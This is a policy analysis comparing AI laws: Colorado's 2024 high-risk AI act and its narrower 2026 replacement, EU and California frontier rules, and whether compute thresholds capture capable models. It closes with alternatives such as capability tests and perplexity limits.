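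The bans on sexual images extend the Act to a harm that its systemic-risk tier can miss. They apply regardless of training compute, so they cover the older image models that Hacker and colleagues worried about. A general image generator falls under the bans if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider has not taken adequate precautions.

### Colorado's "high-risk" system

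In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in everyday decisions. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) also required developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation, including a copyright policy. Lawmakers removed that requirement and kept the rules on how AI is used.

The enacted version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined a "high-risk artificial intelligence system" as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to, or terms for, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Companies had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included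 unlawful differences in effect as well as in treatment. Companies that used high-risk systems also had to assess the systems' impact every year.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Lawmakers postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and companies worried about cost, some of which warned that technology firms would avoid the state.

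Pressure also came from outside the legislature. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court, and President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending case delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

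### "Automated decision-making technology"

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps the term "consequential decision" but drops "high-risk", "artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination".

| | 2024 act | 2026 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI that infers how to produce its outputs | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in decisions about a person, with listed exceptions |
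| Link to the decision | Output assists the decision and *could* alter the outcome | Output is more than a minimal factor and *does* affect the outcome |
| Areas | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Work | Any employment opportunity | Only jobs that may create an employer-employee relationship |
| People protected | Colorado residents | Also others whom a company evaluates for opportunities in Colorado |
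| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care and yearly impact assessments | No such duties, but existing discrimination law applies |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review as far as commercially reasonable |

The new statute's definition of the technology is wider in one respect. It does not require the system to infer anything, so a fixed formula that scores tenants on their income and rent history could count. But the statute requires a closer link between the system and the decision. Suppose a recruiter sees a program's score for each applicant but also reads every CV. The 2024 act covered the program because the score could have changed the result. Under the new statute, somebody has to show that it did, which is hard if the recruiter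 claims to have ignored it. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that California's privacy rules exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, while Colorado's statute has no such blanket exclusion.

The statute is narrower than its list of seven areas suggests. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if an existing Colorado law on algorithms covers them. It exempts most health-care organisations from the main duties, except in employment decisions, though they must tell patients that they use such technology. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention. But Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* notes that the statute removes conditional exemptions that the 2024 act gave some federally regulated organisations, which brings many of them into scope.

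Discrimination by a computer program remains illegal in Colorado, but the state has dropped the duty to look for it in advance. That duty mattered because a rejected applicant rarely knows how a program treated everyone else. For people who sue, the new statute adds a requirement that courts divide fault between the developer and the company that used the program, and it prevents either one from using a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

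### Do use-based and model-based laws compete?

In 2023, critics of the word "frontier" feared that it would push present harms off the agenda. Laws on frontier models and catastrophic risk face a similar objection, that they draw effort away from addressing discrimination and surveillance. The usual reply is that different harms need different laws, and that a legislature can pass both kinds.

Since 2025, laws on how AI is used have done worse than laws on the models themselves. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on time, but its duties for hiring and credit systems were delayed. California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier AI, while Colorado replaced its act on everyday decisions before it took effect. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also vetoed a 2026 bill that would have stopped companies using surveillance data about consumers or workers to set prices or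 wages, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* (2026).

But the reasons people gave for these setbacks had little to do with frontier models. The EU blamed late standards and missing authorities. For Colorado, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites worries about overregulation, and it finds the same worries in the EU's delay and the Trump administration's campaign against state laws. A law on consequential decisions has many more potential opponents than a frontier law, because it affects employers, banks and landlords throughout a state, while a frontier law places its full duties on a handful of companies.

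Frontier laws also lost their strongest provisions in this period. New York removed its ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk, much as Colorado removed its duty of reasonable care, but both states kept disclosure requirements. Resistance to costly rules in general explains this pattern better than a shift of attention from one harm to another.

The evidence is clearer that opponents of one kind of law recommend the other instead. In September 2023 about fifteen industry associations, including the software group BSA, asked EU negotiators to focus on high-risk uses and spare general-purpose systems from strict requirements, as Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports. Colorado's 2024 act regulated uses, yet that December BSA (2024) proposed defining "high-risk" in the act by a system's intended purpose,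 which could have excluded a general tool that an employer chose to use for hiring. BSA's positions are consistent, since both would regulate AI by its intended purpose. Still, when a company opposes one kind of law and supports the other, its support is weak evidence that it will accept the second kind when a legislature proposes it.

Some lawmakers have worked on both kinds at once. The AI Act contains both, and the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have left in place state laws on how businesses use AI. The evidence on surveillance is thinner. The EU's rules for high-risk police and biometric systems are subject to the same delay, but its outright bans on practices such as building face databases by indiscriminate scraping have applied since February 2025. Neither Colorado statute lists policing among the areas it covers.

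These few cases cannot show how much time legislators would have given to discrimination without proposals for frontier laws. But they do show that the reply that separate laws suit separate harms works only if the other law is in force. Leaving discrimination off the mandatory list in the EU's code of practice was partly justified by the high-risk rules for hiring and lending, which now start sixteen months late. If a biased program rejects someone's job or loan application in Paris in early 2027, they can still sue under discrimination and data protection law, but the AI Act will not yet require the provider to have checked its training data for bias.

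## Do the compute thresholds catch the models they were meant for?

The strictest frontier rules mostly apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations, whereas a law on hiring software applies regardless of how much compute the underlying model used. Lawmakers chose the thresholds with particular models in mind. The EU's 10^25 was low enough to include GPT-4, and California's 10^26 was meant to catch the generation after the models of early 2024. The EU threshold now covers dozens of models, some long outdated, while several leading models of 2026 fall below California's.

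### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. It names 22 more that probably took less but that it cannot rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the current total must be higher. The list includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2, a largely forgotten 2023 model estimated at 1.0 × 10^25. Only two of the 25 models with numerical estimates exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative.

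Where a developer discloses enough, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying parameters by training text, or chips by training time. Otherwise it often plots the test scores of models whose compute is known and finds the amount of compute that would fit the score of the model in question. To check this second method, it hid the known figures for several models and estimated them again. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 4.6 × 10^24.

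Estimating training compute from scores also tends to overestimate it for newer models, because better training methods raise scores without extra compute. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way. Such estimates can't be used to test whether compute tracks capability, since they are based on the assumption that it does.

Counting chips leaves a wide range too. Suppose an outsider knows that a developer ran 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit, and Epoch AI assumes that training runs achieve 20% to 60% of the maximum:

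low: 25,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.2 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.3 × 10^25

high: 25,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.6 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26

The outsider still could not tell whether the model was above California's threshold.

Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, warns that indirect estimates of compute can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, finds that half of the notable models have no estimate at all, including almost every leading model of the past year. Public information about compute is therefore scarcest for the models that frontier laws are meant to cover.

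Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it as they have been since 2010. In the median case, about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Under more cautious and more aggressive assumptions about investment and the number of developers, the projections ranged from 10 to 80 for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

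Both forecasts concern how many models a regulator would have to deal with. Epoch AI counted distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, did not add to the total. A law that treated each release as a separate model would cover more models. The projection also left out algorithmic progress because there was little evidence about its effect on investment, but this omission now looks important.

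### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives rare first-hand evidence. It reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic had corrected an earlier overestimate, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025).

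Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and outsiders cannot check it because he did not publish a figure for each model. Still, it suggests that the number of models above 10^26 is closer to the low end of Epoch AI's range than a simple extrapolation would imply.

Under California's law, a company can be covered even if some of its models fall below the threshold, because it becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model above it. Anthropic has probably done so. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 operations and that several recent Opus models used less. If so, Anthropic, with revenue above $500 million, would have the full duties of a large frontier developer.

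SB 53's main duties concern frontier *models*. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only risks involving a frontier model. Anthropic would therefore not have to publish a report on an Opus model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or include it in its assessment of catastrophic risk, however capable the model was, though it could do so voluntarily. The July 2025 draft would have covered some of these smaller models, but lawmakers removed them from the bill that September.

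A competitor that used equally efficient methods and never trained anything larger would have no duties under SB 53. New York's amended law has the same gap because it adopted California's rule. The gap matters more if the rules become stricter. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight".

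Kaplan's figures are less of a problem for the EU. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations is outside California's definition but well inside the EU's strictest tier. But Kaplan added that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26, and some of those could be below 10^25 too.

### Which training counts

Because California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a series of updates can bring a model into scope. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each of which adds 1.5 × 10^25 to the version before it:

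6 × 10^25 + 3 × (1.5 × 10^25) = 1.05 × 10^26

The third update is a frontier model, although the first two were not and no single run came close to the threshold.

The same rule makes Anthropic's figures a little harder to interpret. According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said they include reinforcement learning. The Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, describes them in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) as figures for a single training run. If they leave out compute used to train earlier versions, some of these models might exceed 10^26 operations under California's rule.

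California and the EU treat companies that adapt somebody else's model differently. The California Department of Technology describes a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold, so the compute used to train an open model does not seem to count towards the total of a start-up that fine-tunes it. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it adds more than one-third of the original compute. A business that adds 7 × 10^25 operations to an open model that took 2 × 10^26 has added 35%, so it becomes a provider in the EU but apparently not a frontier developer in California.

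### Why compute and capability come apart

The most general reason the thresholds can miss capable models is that training methods steadily improve. Nesov illustrates this with a recent example based on guesses. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods found in 2026 make each operation three times as effective, a developer could now match it with 10^26. California's law would not cover the new model, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

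Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion, a large unreleased model, to generate training data for smaller ones, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. The smaller model benefits from the large model's training run, but its own compute total remains low.

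The EU closes part of this gap by counting the operations that produce synthetic data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. If a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens for a smaller model to learn from, that adds:

2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24

This is a fifth of the EU threshold. The compute used to train the large model, which might have been a hundred times as much, probably does not count toward it.

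Reinforcement learning counts toward the compute thresholds in both California and the EU, but an operation used for it may add more of a dangerous skill than an operation used for pre-training. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes a test, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model trained this way can outperform one that was only pre-trained on more text. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pre-training run, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. This is only the analyst's belief about OpenAI's view, and better data could also explain the difference.

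The last mechanism operates after training, when a model can improve its results by producing more text as it works through a problem, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computation they used per task in training from newer ones that continue to improve well past it. A user with a large budget can get results from the newer kind that its developer never saw during training. Computation used after training doesn't count towards a training threshold, so the model's legal status stays the same however much its users spend.

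### One model under every definition

Suppose an American company with $300 million in annual revenue trains a language model from scratch, using 5 × 10^25 operations. The company has never trained a larger model and offers this one only as an online service. The model is somewhat behind the leading models overall but excellent at breaking into computer networks. The company also sells it in the EU and Colorado as a tool for ranking job applicants.

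| Definition | Covered? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) | Yes | Dangerous cyber capability |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No | Behind the most advanced models |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework, if the company had adopted it | Yes | Cybersecurity is a tracked category |
| Anthropic's July 2026 thresholds, if the company had adopted them | No | None concerns cyber attacks |
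| Order 14110, "dual-use foundation model" | Yes, with tens of billions of parameters | Serious risk to security |
| Order 14110, reporting duty | No | Below 10^26 |
| Order 14409, "covered frontier model" | Probably | Result of a classified cyber test |
| EU, general-purpose model | Yes | Above 10^23 and writes text |
| EU, systemic risk | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Above 10^25 |
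| EU, high-risk system | Yes, with duties from December 2027 | Ranks job applicants |
| SB 1047, first text (February 2024) | Probably | Performs as well as a 2024 model above 10^26 |
| SB 1047, as passed | No | Below 10^26 |
| California's SB 53 | No | Below 10^26 |
| New York's RAISE Act, both versions | No | Below 10^26 and not distilled |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | No | Below 10^26 |
| Colorado's 2026 statute | Yes, from January 2027 | Affects hiring decisions |

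The EU would require the company to assess the model for cyber offence, but California would require nothing, because its threshold excludes the model regardless of what harm it could cause.

The $300 million in revenue doesn't change the result in any row. In California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, revenue affects only how heavy the duties are for a developer that has already passed 10^26 operations. Doubling the revenue to $600 million without changing the compute would not make any of these laws apply.

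If the company had also trained a larger model using more than 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer in California, and the law would apply to it. But the original model, which is good at hacking, would still not count as a frontier model.

The hiring tool triggers separate duties, which would apply even if the model were much smaller and had no cyber skills. If the company withdrew the tool, the EU would still place the model in the systemic-risk tier.

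### The case for keeping a compute threshold

Compute has practical advantages that the table does not show, and they are relevant to the new definitions that California's Department of Technology recommends. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

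Compute does well on the first two. It does worse on the third than its defenders hoped because independent estimates vary widely, but they vary because companies keep their figures secret, not because of the unit itself. Ritchie points out that companies already have the numbers and could publish them immediately. A law that required publication would make its own threshold easier to check, though it would need to set a common method of counting.

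If compute is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, missing a dangerous model is a worse error than testing a harmless one. That is a reason to set the threshold low and to lower it as methods improve. In June 2026, Anthropic recommended cutting the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its present level, according to the Liberty Times.

Set at 10^25 FLOP, such a filter would have caught the invented model, although a rule limited to large developers might still have exempted the company. It would also have caught GPT-4 and, within a few years, hundreds of other models. Catching that many seems tolerable if the first duty is only a notification and a short set of tests, but it is harder to justify if the full duties apply to every model above the threshold, as in the EU.

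### Four alternatives

**Capability tests** would select the invented model for the right reason. Their usual weakness is timing, since they come after training, but newer models have introduced a second. If performance keeps rising with the computation used to run the model, the result depends on how much the tester spends. A model that fails to break into a network with $100 of computing might succeed with $10,000. Tillman expects this to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. A law would have to state the budget, or at least require testers to report how performance changes as the budget grows.

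A threshold based on a company's revenue or spending would deal best with the gap that Kaplan's figures show. If a law covered every powerful model from a company that spends billions on AI, Anthropic could not move such a model out of scope by training it efficiently. Kaplan still regards compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a company's total compute use may be more informative than the amount used in one training run. But no measure of company size would catch a small firm that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

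**A relative standard** could cover models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. In Epoch AI's median case, this would limit coverage to 11 of the notable models released in 2030. The drawback is that a rival's larger run could remove a model from coverage. If Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, were the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 and the invented model would be just above it. If a rival then used 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the model would no longer be covered, even though its hacking skills hadn't changed. Applying the standard would also require knowing how much compute the largest run used, and compute figures for most leading models aren't public.

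In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki proposed the limits as a way to pace development rather than as a legal definition, but a law could cover any model below a stated perplexity.

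A perplexity threshold would not become outdated in the same way as a compute threshold, because better pre-training methods lower perplexity even when the number of operations stays the same. But perplexity measures the model before reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, and leaves out computation at the time of use. Kaplan also thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

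Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that developers could game it, since a very capable model could do without the letter Z. Suppose a developer removes some words from the training text, so that the model gives one token in a hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one in eight. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of each probability:

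before: ln 8 ≈ 2.08, so perplexity is 8

after: 0.99 × 2.08 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 2.20, so perplexity is about 9

The developer has made the model look weaker without necessarily making it worse at anything dangerous. A regulator could respond by fixing the test text and inspecting the training data, but Pachocki already lists comparison between companies as a difficulty. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing development, and that it could be part of a larger scheme. The limit would probably do little about the invented model if, as seems likely, the company had used reinforcement learning to teach it to hack.
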